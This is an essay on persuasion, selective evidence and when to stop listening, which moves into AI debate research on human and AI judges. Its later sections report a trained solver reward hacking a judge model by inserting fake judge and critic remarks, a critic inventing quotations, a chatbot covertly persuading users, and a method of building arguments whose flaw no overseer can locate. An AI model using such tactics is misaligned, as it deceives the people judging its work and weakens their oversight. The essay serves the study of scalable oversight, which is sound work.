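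Choosing what to leave out can be hard when facts interact, because a fact that looks harmful to the arguer's case alone may help it in combination with others. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that the arguer's problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't protect a judge in easy cases like the ten tests, where the prosecutor only has to drop the unfavourable results. The same proof covers an arguer who leaves the evidence unchanged and looks for a favourable interpretation of it.

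### Supplying an interpretation instead of evidence

An ideal judge knows how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent. Real judges often need someone to tell them, and *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies how an arguer can use that need to influence them. The judge in the paper picks whichever proposed interpretation makes the known facts most likely, then applies Bayes' rule as if that interpretation were correct.

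In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed, and initially considers every success rate equally likely. In truth, the entrepreneur's success rate has never changed, so the investor should give the sixth company a 57% chance. A persuader raises that forecast to 80% by suggesting that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count.

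The investor believes the persuader because the false story fits the record better. A constant success rate had a 1.7% chance of producing exactly this record, while the persuader's story, in which the rate changed, had an 8.3% chance. The persuader chose the moment of the change after seeing the record, and the investor does not account for that.

There is still a limit. To win, a story must make the evidence at least as likely as the judge's own interpretation does. The belief it produces therefore cannot exceed

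prior belief ÷ probability of the evidence under the judge's own interpretation.

Suppose a judge gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and thinks there is an 80% chance that a piece of evidence will turn up. Seeing that evidence can raise the judge's belief in the claim to 37.5% at most. If the judge had put the chance of the evidence turning up at 40%, the limit would be 75%. A persuader can raise the judge's belief further with surprising evidence, because the judge lacks a good explanation for it.

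The persuader can still win every time under this limit. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and expects a test to come back positive or negative equally often. The limit is then 60% for either result. If the test is positive, the prosecutor says that guilty people always test positive and innocent people do so two times in seven. If it is negative, the prosecutor says the same about negative results. Each story matches the judge's expectation that the actual result was 50% likely, and each raises the judge's belief in guilt to 60%. Because the prosecutor chooses the story after seeing the result, the judge reaches 60% either way.

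A judge could not detect this by checking each story against the overall frequency of positive results, as the judge in Ispano's *The perils of a coherent narrative* (2023) does. Both of the prosecutor's stories would pass because each makes positive and negative results equally common. The judge would have to make the prosecutor commit to one story before the test.

Real people do not always choose interpretations this way, but some evidence suggests that many do. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) cites an experiment by Aina and Schneider in which many participants relied only on the best-fitting interpretation.

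### Competing interpretations

Adding an opponent does not solve the problem. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when two persuaders want to move a judge in opposite directions, and the judge will consider any interpretation, the judge returns to their prior belief. The best-fitting story is that the evidence was bound to turn up whatever the truth, which gives the judge no reason to change their belief. Any story that would move the judge must make the evidence less than certain, so it fits less well and the judge rejects it.

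Suppose a test is right 90% of the time and a judge interprets it correctly. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts 27 guilty defendants and 7 innocent ones, and so is right in 90 cases. The defence then claims that contamination in the laboratory would have made each of the 34 positive samples positive anyway. If the judge accepts this and acquits all 34, accuracy falls to 70%. The prosecutor cannot win the convictions back, because no other story can fit the positive results better. The prosecutor also cannot overturn the 66 acquittals, because the judge's belief in guilt after a negative result cannot exceed 0.3/0.66, or 45%.

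The defence reversed every conviction, so the reversals don't show which convictions were wrong. No further reply would change the new verdicts, even though 27 of the 34 are mistaken. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach the same conclusion about juries, whose decisions in their model depend only on the jurors' prior beliefs and on facts that neither lawyer can reinterpret.

An arguer who sticks to the true interpretation is at a disadvantage because the truth often involves chance. If the investor will consider any story about the five companies, an optimistic persuader can raise the forecast to 99% when the only competing story is the true one. An opponent who wants the investor to reach the correct forecast of 57% can keep it down to 76%, but only by telling a false story that implies 57% and fits the evidence better than the truth does.

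Burkovskaya and Starkov consider a stricter judge, who accepts a causal story only when the data rule out every rival. In their example, people with MBAs earn more, but only because ability and social skills make people more likely both to take the degree and to earn well. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree itself raises pay, so it draws the employee's attention to work experience. Experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population but correlated among people with the same earnings. If the employee considers only these three variables, the only explanation that fits is that experience and the degree both raise earnings, so the employee accepts a false conclusion from accurate data.

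The employer then points out the role of ability, but this isn't enough to correct the mistake, because people with MBAs still earn more than equally able people without them. The employer must also identify social skills and, in general, every other common cause, while the school needed only one extra variable. The strict judge can still resist some false stories. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that if one thing causes another, no selection of variables can persuade such a judge that the causation runs the other way.

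## Chains of arguments, and whether to stop listening

People who know that a skilled arguer can mislead them might protect themselves by refusing to change their minds. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy for some subjects in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had fallen for it. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and the cycle repeated several more times.

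A reader can change sides this often without being gullible. The judge who watched the coin boxes changed sides after every new fact, and each change was justified. Alexander learned more from reading Velikovsky's rivals, whose theories also seemed practically proven but contradicted each other. The competing theories explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike, and at most one could be right. A reader who felt 90% sure of each explanation after reading the case for it would have been wrong at least three times.

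Alexander decided that finding an argument about ancient history convincing was no evidence that it was true, and that he would believe the professors of archaeology. He calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false claims come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's belief.

The rival theories show that false claims often convinced him. That does not quite show that the ratio is 1, because a reader who is convinced by most false claims might be convinced by an even larger share of true ones. The table shows how much a convincing argument should change a reader's belief at three ratios.

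| Belief before the argument | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Even a reader who can partly tell good arguments from bad ones loses almost nothing by ignoring arguments for a theory with a 1% chance of being true. On an open question, that reader would lose useful evidence by ignoring the arguments.

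Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and stops listening mainly when he knows little about a field and it is notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks the average uneducated person should go further and reject any belief that sounds weird, since politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking lovers could otherwise argue them into anything.

### What refusing to listen costs

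People who reject every weird-sounding belief reject the true ones too. Alexander points out that in some circles it is weird to believe that astrology doesn't work.

Refusing to argue can also hurt people who want to hear both sides. In a later essay, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls being impressed as a teenager by arguments for Atlantis that pointed to supposed ruins under the sea. He looked up the sceptics' replies and found mockery, accusations of racism and the claim that no mainstream historian believed any of it. The sceptics may have had better uses for their time, but a reader who wanted to compare arguments could find them on only one side. Alexander later appealed to mainstream historians in much the same way to justify his own beliefs about the ancient world.

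Doctors take something of a middle course by waiting for repeated studies, and for organisations to review them all and recommend what to conclude. Alexander once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and then complain that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. If the second complaint is accurate, a doctor who adopted every new finding would be wrong at least half the time. Waiting lets doctors adopt true findings eventually, but it depends on somebody else having the time and skill to check them.

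Alexander thinks that people who take strange ideas seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. He is glad that such people exist and that they are a minority.

The reversal test is useless once a judge has stopped listening. No critic can then reverse the judge's verdict, however misleading the earlier arguments were, so the verdict's survival is not evidence that it is right.

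### Ignoring evidence against what one knows

Alexander stops listening because he cannot tell who is right, whereas the *dogmatism paradox* concerns people who know who is right and seem entitled to ignore all evidence to the contrary. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version the next year.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a driver who knows that their car is in the car park. If the car is there, any evidence that it isn't must be misleading. Doug, a reliable colleague, then reports seeing a car just like it being towed away. The driver concludes that Doug's report is misleading and ignores it. The same reasoning would let the driver ignore a phone call from the towing company, and even the empty parking space.

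Harman replies that people can lose knowledge by gaining evidence. Before Doug speaks, the driver knows that any such report would be misleading. After Doug speaks, the driver may no longer know where the car is, and so may no longer know that the report is misleading.

Suppose the driver starts out 95% sure that the car is there, and Doug's report is 50 times as likely if the car is gone. The report lowers the odds that the car is there from 19:1 to 19:50, a probability of about 28%. If the car is there, the report is still certain to be misleading. But the driver can no longer use that fact to dismiss the report, because the chance that it is misleading is now also only 28%.

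Harman's reply applies only once the evidence has arrived, so it doesn't help against a dogmatist who acts early. Salow's *Fallibility and Dogmatism* (2024) explains that people who still know something could take a pill that would prevent them from ever changing their minds about it, or could avoid everyone who disagrees.

It also fails for weak evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can dismiss a run of heads as misleading, provided the run is too short to destroy that knowledge. Dismissing weak evidence may even seem to strengthen the case for what one believes. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the elementary electric charge with charged droplets, they discounted some of the droplets whose results fell far outside the plausible range, which made the measurement more precise. The philosopher Rachel Fraser considers this reasoning viciously circular. A defender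 could reply that when a jigsaw puzzle has been mixed with pieces from another box, it makes sense to put the strays away once a set of pieces fits together perfectly.

### Whether free evidence can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good gave a general reason to listen when he proved in 1967 that gathering evidence maximises the expected value of a decision, as long as gathering it takes almost no resources.

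Suppose a person holds 1,000 beliefs, each with 90% confidence, and 900 of them are true. A source that is right 95% of the time checks them all. It contradicts 45 of the true beliefs and 95 of the false ones. If the person changes sides whenever the source disagrees, 950 of the resulting beliefs are true. The dogmatist is right that the person loses 45 true beliefs by listening, but listening also corrects 95 false ones, and nobody could have told in advance which were which.

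A less reliable source would do no harm either. If the source is right only 80% of the time, a contradiction lowers confidence in a belief from 90% to 69%, so the person should keep every belief and would still have 900 true ones.

Bob Beddor used Good's result to argue against the dogmatist who acts early. He argues that it is irrational to intend an act one can foresee will be irrational, and that discarding free evidence will be irrational when the time comes.

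All this assumes that people interpret the evidence correctly. Salow assumes this too, and accepts that when they don't, avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic. Alexander's policy is therefore not a case of the paradox. He stopped listening because he had found that he could not weigh arguments about ancient history. Nor was the evidence available without effort, since he thought he would need thirty years of study to judge it for himself.

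Salow adds another exception, which bears on critics. A football fan who has read that Arsenal won can reasonably go on believing it after reading a newspaper that somebody picked *because* it reports a different result, since someone who looks hard enough can usually find a mistaken newspaper. A critic whose job is to attack every verdict is like the person who picked the newspaper. A judge who knows this can discount the mere fact that the critic has an objection, much as an ideal judge discounts selected evidence.

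Good's argument treats almost everything we know as having some chance of being false. Salow wants a reply that works without this assumption. In one example, a traveller picks up a suitcase that feels like about 15 kg, and so believes that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. The traveller could find out whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. A dogmatist would argue that finding out can only do harm. If the suitcase is lighter, nothing changes, and if it is heavier, the traveller will start to doubt the true belief that it weighs less than 18 kg.

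Salow answers that finding out makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg, so the traveller should consider what to believe in that case. The original estimate would then have been badly off, and the suitcase might well weigh more than 18 kg. The traveller therefore has no reason to think the belief would be worth protecting.

### Defending an answer one never gave

A dogmatist knows which belief to protect, but people can also lose track of what they believe and end up defending the opposite view, even though nobody has argued for it.

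Hall, Johansson and Strandberg demonstrated this with a conjuring trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement was that governments should not be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read out some of the answers and explain them. Turning the page had peeled away a hidden slip of paper, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that they should be.

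People noticed only 47% of the changes, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one change, and 53% argued unequivocally for the reverse of their original view at least once. Hall and colleagues excluded neutral answers, so these were not just people with no opinion. Even when people had chosen an extreme end of the scale, they missed 31% of the changes. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

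Many people, then, argued for whichever answer was on the page. A judge who gives coherent reasons for a verdict may not have reached it for those reasons, and might have defended the opposite verdict just as fluently. This makes it harder to tell sound verdicts from unsound ones by asking judges to explain them.

The trick differs from winning an argument because the participants were looking at their own ratings and had little reason to suspect the page. The researchers also revealed the trick at the end of the session, so nobody knows how long the new opinions would have lasted. Hall and colleagues suggest that some might have become permanent, but a person who had defended e-mail monitoring for a minute could also have returned to their old view.

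### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers have far more practice than most people at comparing moral cases and looking for inconsistencies. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order of the cases still affects their judgments. They used several types of moral dilemma, including the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path.

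People were more likely to judge the two actions as morally equivalent if they saw Push first. One explanation is that someone who has just condemned pushing feels some pressure to condemn flipping the switch too, while someone who has just approved of flipping the switch still finds pushing repellent. In the belief-adjustment model, the later item often has more influence, but here the earlier case changed how people judged the later one. The philosophers shifted about as much as the other groups.

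The order of the cases also affected which general principles some philosophers accepted. The *doctrine of double effect* holds, roughly, that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them, which gives a reason to treat Push and Switch differently. Philosophers who had seen Push first were more likely to reject the doctrine. But order did not significantly affect philosophers' views on whether harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman later described the evidence on principles as tentative.

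In a follow-up study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Neither this nor familiarity with the trolley problem, expertise in the subject or a stable prior opinion reduced the effect of order. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed these findings.

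Fifteen seconds is little time for reflection, and people who saw the cases in different orders might come to agree after months of thought. But many of these philosophers had presumably thought about such cases years earlier. If that had settled their views, the order of two short paragraphs should have affected them less than it affected everyone else.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These experiments suggest that someone could lead a person almost anywhere through a long series of small steps, but the best test so far of gradual persuasion outside a survey suggests that this is much harder.

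Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

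Timing may explain part of the gap, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, the 21 points would shrink to about 8, still far more than 1.

The covert chatbot could also argue only when its topic came up. People who seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy give it few chances to argue, so the result does not show that they would have resisted a long series of arguments. Velez and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the impressive effects in such experiments carry over to the wider world.

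The 21-point effect is the more relevant one for jurors and debate judges, who have to sit through the argument and then decide. Most other people can protect themselves by changing the subject, without any theory of when to stop listening.

### When reflection could end in different places

A chain of arguments about a matter of fact has gone wrong if it ends at a false answer, even if nobody can tell. It is less clear that questions of value have right answers.

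Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a popular view he calls *idealizing subjectivism*. It holds that what people should value depends on what idealised versions of themselves would value, for instance if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through. On this view, people can be wrong about their own values even if no moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

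The view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value has a problem if careful reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions. Imagine a philosopher who would reject the doctrine of double effect after thinking about Push and then Switch, but would accept it after thinking about them in the opposite order. Neither order involves a factual mistake, so the philosopher has two idealised versions with different values. Asking which order they would prefer on reflection doesn't help, because the answer may also depend on the order in which they reflect. The problems Carlsmith raises for the view include circularity and indeterminacy.

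The order in which an ideal judge hears evidence about facts does not change the judge's final odds. Nothing guarantees this for values, because once a person accepts an argument about what matters, later arguments may seem better or worse to them than they would have before.

A defender of the view could accept that there are several endpoints, and say that what the philosopher should value is settled only where they agree. Both versions of the philosopher presumably think that five deaths are worse than one, so that would be settled, but the doctrine of double effect would remain open. This works well if the endpoints have a lot in common. But if, for every value, some sequence of good arguments could lead a person to give it up, the endpoints would agree on nothing, just as the reversal test flags every argument when the critics are skilled enough.

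Another option is to count only some routes. Most people would rule out reflection based on false information, or guided by someone with an interest in the result. They could also remove some effects of order by considering Push and Switch side by side. Each rule reduces the number of endpoints, but people have to choose the rules using the attitudes they already have. Carlsmith worries that this gives their attitudes about *procedures* unjustified authority over their other attitudes. Suppose a woman is sure that torture is wrong, but she also approves of a way of reflecting that turns out to lead her to defend it. She could conclude that torture is sometimes fine or that the procedure is flawed. The second conclusion resembles the dogmatist's dismissal of contrary evidence, but unlike the driver, who can check the car park, she has no independent way to find out whether she was right.

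Carlsmith imagines choosing between creating the favourite world of a vastly enhanced version of himself and a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He considers the puppies a fairly safe choice, because he can see their appeal. He accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose to give some weight to what an idealised self would want. But he thinks the authority of any such self comes from that choice. On this view, the philosopher with two possible endpoints cannot discover which is correct, and has to use their current values to decide what to care about.

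## What happens to verdicts when both sides are argued

On questions of fact, a judge who cannot resist a single arguer may reach the right answer more often when someone argues the other side. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 human judges.

### One arguer or two

The researchers' ten little-known topics included mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The second is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

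Participants first chose between two general claims, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose one of the two specific statements, heard the arguments and chose again, without looking anything up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in both formats. As a consultant, it defended the true statement about half the time. In the debates, two copies of it wrote their turns simultaneously, so neither had the advantage of speaking second.

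| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Reversals away from the truth, as a share of all judges | 22.5% | 4.35% |
| Reversals toward the truth, as a share of all judges | 20.0% | 20.65% |
| Right verdicts reversed | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Wrong verdicts reversed | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Reversal ratio (wrong verdicts' rate divided by right ones') | 0.9 | 3.3 |
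| Accuracy before and after | 51%, 49% | 41%, 58% |

Judges who were right at the start switched to the wrong verdict about a quarter as often in the debate as in the consultancy. Having an opponent did not make judges correct more of their wrong verdicts.

In the consultancy, about half the judges would have had a consultant arguing for the side they already favored. If few of them switched, the consultant must have won over most of the judges it argued against, whichever side it was on. The judges became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate.

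The debate's ratio of 3.3 depends on just four judges who switched from a right verdict to a wrong one. Two more would have lowered it to 2.2. Two other groups went through the same steps before a group discussion. In one, debate reversed 21 of 61 wrong verdicts and 7 of 66 right ones, almost the same rates as before. In the other, it reversed 18 of 52 wrong verdicts but also 14 of 53 right ones. Across all 324 judges, debate reversed 35% of wrong verdicts and 16% of right ones, a ratio of 2.2. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.3.

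A ratio of about 2 is encouraging for debate, but it doesn't measure how well a critic can answer an argument that has already convinced the judge, which is the critic's task in the reversal test. These judges had not yet heard an argument, and their prior beliefs were often little better than guesses. A judge who has just listened to a persuasive consultant may be harder to move, in either direction.

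The debaters on the false side also had an unusually hard job. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with one of the general claims, so the debater who defended the false account of aviation policy also had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, which the opponent could rebut just by mentioning Concorde. Demski noted that a liar who could choose what to lie about would choose something easier to defend.

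When the researchers grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. In groups that discussed the case after a debate, accuracy did not improve, going from 63% to 62%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI judges

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps AI judges much less when they are weaker than the debaters. Among the five commercial models they tested without assigning a prior belief, accuracy rose significantly only for GPT-5.2. But these models were right about 85% of the time or more before the debate, so accuracy could rise only if the reversal ratio was high. Debate looks more helpful when right and wrong initial verdicts are analysed separately.

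| Judge | Wrong verdicts reversed | Right verdicts reversed | Reversal ratio | Ratio needed to improve accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | 36 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 | No right verdicts lost | 13.1 |

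All five models, including the three whose accuracy fell, were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one. The arguments may only partly explain this, because a model is likely to be less sure of its wrong answers and so easier to sway.

To get a larger number of wrong verdicts, the researchers instructed half the judges to hold the false general belief and half to hold the true one. The ratio was then 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.2 for GPT-5.2, 1.7 for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.3 for GPT-4o and 6.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Debate made Claude more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false. The researchers told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they met strong reasons, so some of the judges' resistance to changing their views may have been role-playing.

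Much smaller models did badly for a simpler reason. They tended to favor whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B, with no assigned belief, chose the right statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42% when it came second.

The results for panels could count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the judges read a debate, gave their verdicts and then discussed the case. A judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. In panels of seven, minority judges gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. The judges with the right answer gave in more often despite being more confident.

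This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it may have arisen because the false beliefs took hold more firmly than the true ones. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed five models with varied personas. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up wrong answers 27.8% of the time and right ones 11.1% of the time. A lone judge among copies of itself may be responding mostly to being outnumbered.

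### What the debaters know and the judge does not

Earlier debate experiments produced conflicting results, partly because the debaters' advantage over the judge varied between experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* then found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found the same with AI debaters, and also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

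When the judge can't see the source text, the honest side can quote it as evidence. Debate helps less when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than reasoning better about it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) found that when no information was hidden, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own.

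The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were like the judges who could not see the text, because the debaters knew facts that the human judges did not. Many of the AI judges already knew those facts. This could explain why the human judges gained more than the AI judges, although people and models differ in other ways too.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also sorted judges by their prior beliefs, but used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people tend to have firmer opinions. Their human judges started out more accurate than Carro and colleagues' and gained less from debate.

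### Judges who defer instead of checking

People can look like good judges of an AI system without evaluating anything it tells them. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people answered hard questions after talking to a language model. The experiment had encouraged researchers, though it did not involve debate, because people with the model outscored both people alone and the model alone.

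Recchia and colleagues found that, on general knowledge questions, people whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. People who sent none did best, perhaps because they answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model's answer when they did not.

A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and would score about 65 by guessing the rest, while the model gets 75% right. Copying the model on the other 70 would raise the person's score to about 82. But on questions where the person knows nothing, they only match the model's 75% and provide no oversight.

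In a follow-up experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues added a one-turn debate, in which GPT-3.5 generated an argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it and 73% for those who also read the two arguments. The debate may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers. In the main experiment, which did not use debate, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

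AI judges can defer to a critic as well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. This comes closer to the reversal test than Carro and colleagues' design, because the critic replied to an argument for a particular answer and the researchers could compare verdicts reached with and without a critic. But the critic did not have to attack right answers.

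With a critic, judges in three of the five model pairings accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right solutions about as often as before. The critic made no clear difference in the other two, where Elasky and colleagues found that the critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less. When the model gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time after hearing only the solver, but 31% of the time in a full debate, where it tended to summarise the critique instead of verifying it.

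Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, and the weak critic and the passive judge always occurred together, so they cannot tell which was to blame. Either would harm the reversal test. A judge who accepts criticism without checking it, for example, will drop right and wrong verdicts alike.

### Training the arguers to win

The debaters in these experiments had not practised against their judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to teach a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to persuade a weaker judge model that its answers to mathematics problems were correct. The judge never changed, so Gemini had time to discover the judge's weaknesses.

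Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and the judge's own reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6%, and stayed near that level instead of collapsing. A solver trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

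The critic had an incentive to reverse every verdict. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to be honest. In preliminary experiments with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Because it could reverse nearly any verdict, the reversal test would have been useless. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They expect critics to learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

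The judge was easier to fool when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. With this weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debates with the stronger judge.

In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but that was not enough to make it persuasive. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

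### A flaw that neither side can find

All these debates were short enough to read in full. AI safety researchers also hope to use debate on arguments far too long for any person to read. One debater would break the argument into a few subclaims, and the opponent would choose one to dispute. The first debater would then break that subclaim into smaller ones, and so on until they reached a claim that a person could check. The judge would see only a small part of the argument, but a flaw anywhere could still make the dishonest side lose, because the opponent would choose to dispute the subclaim that contained it.

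This requires the opponent to know where the flaw is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, their term for an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but finding them is far harder. The debate could go as follows.

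1. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Someone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times.
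4. The honest debater has to guess which claim to dispute, and the dishonest debater splits that range in two again.
5. The debate almost certainly ends with a small range that contains no factor, so the judge checks a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, claiming that it contains an error without saying where. The two situations look nearly identical to the judge. In each, one debater defends a long argument and the other says it must contain a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

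Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work for long, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find but errors in a short proof are easy to find. They worry more about a general recipe that worked on all the physics problems they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater asserts it, uses it to support their answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. The debater never needs to know which assumptions are false, so watching them closely would not reveal the flaw.

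Obfuscation weakens the reversal test however the judge responds to it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the critic can make the judge check 20. If the judge rejects an argument only when a check exposes a false step, the critic has a 2% chance of reversing the verdict on this one and no chance of reversing the verdict on a sound one. A judge who was 80% confident in an argument should then be only 80.3% confident after it survives such a critic. If the judge instead accepts the general complaint that a long argument probably contains a mistake, the critic can reverse the verdict on every long argument, including the sound ones.

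### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that don't require the critic to find the flaw. The *prover*, Alice, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The *estimator*, Bob, estimates the probability that the answer and each subclaim are true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and a human judge checks the claim they reach in the last round.

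Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. In the earlier rounds, the error is the difference between Bob's probability for a claim and what his probabilities for the supporting subclaims imply. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human's verdict. Alice also earns points at the start if Bob considers her answer likely.

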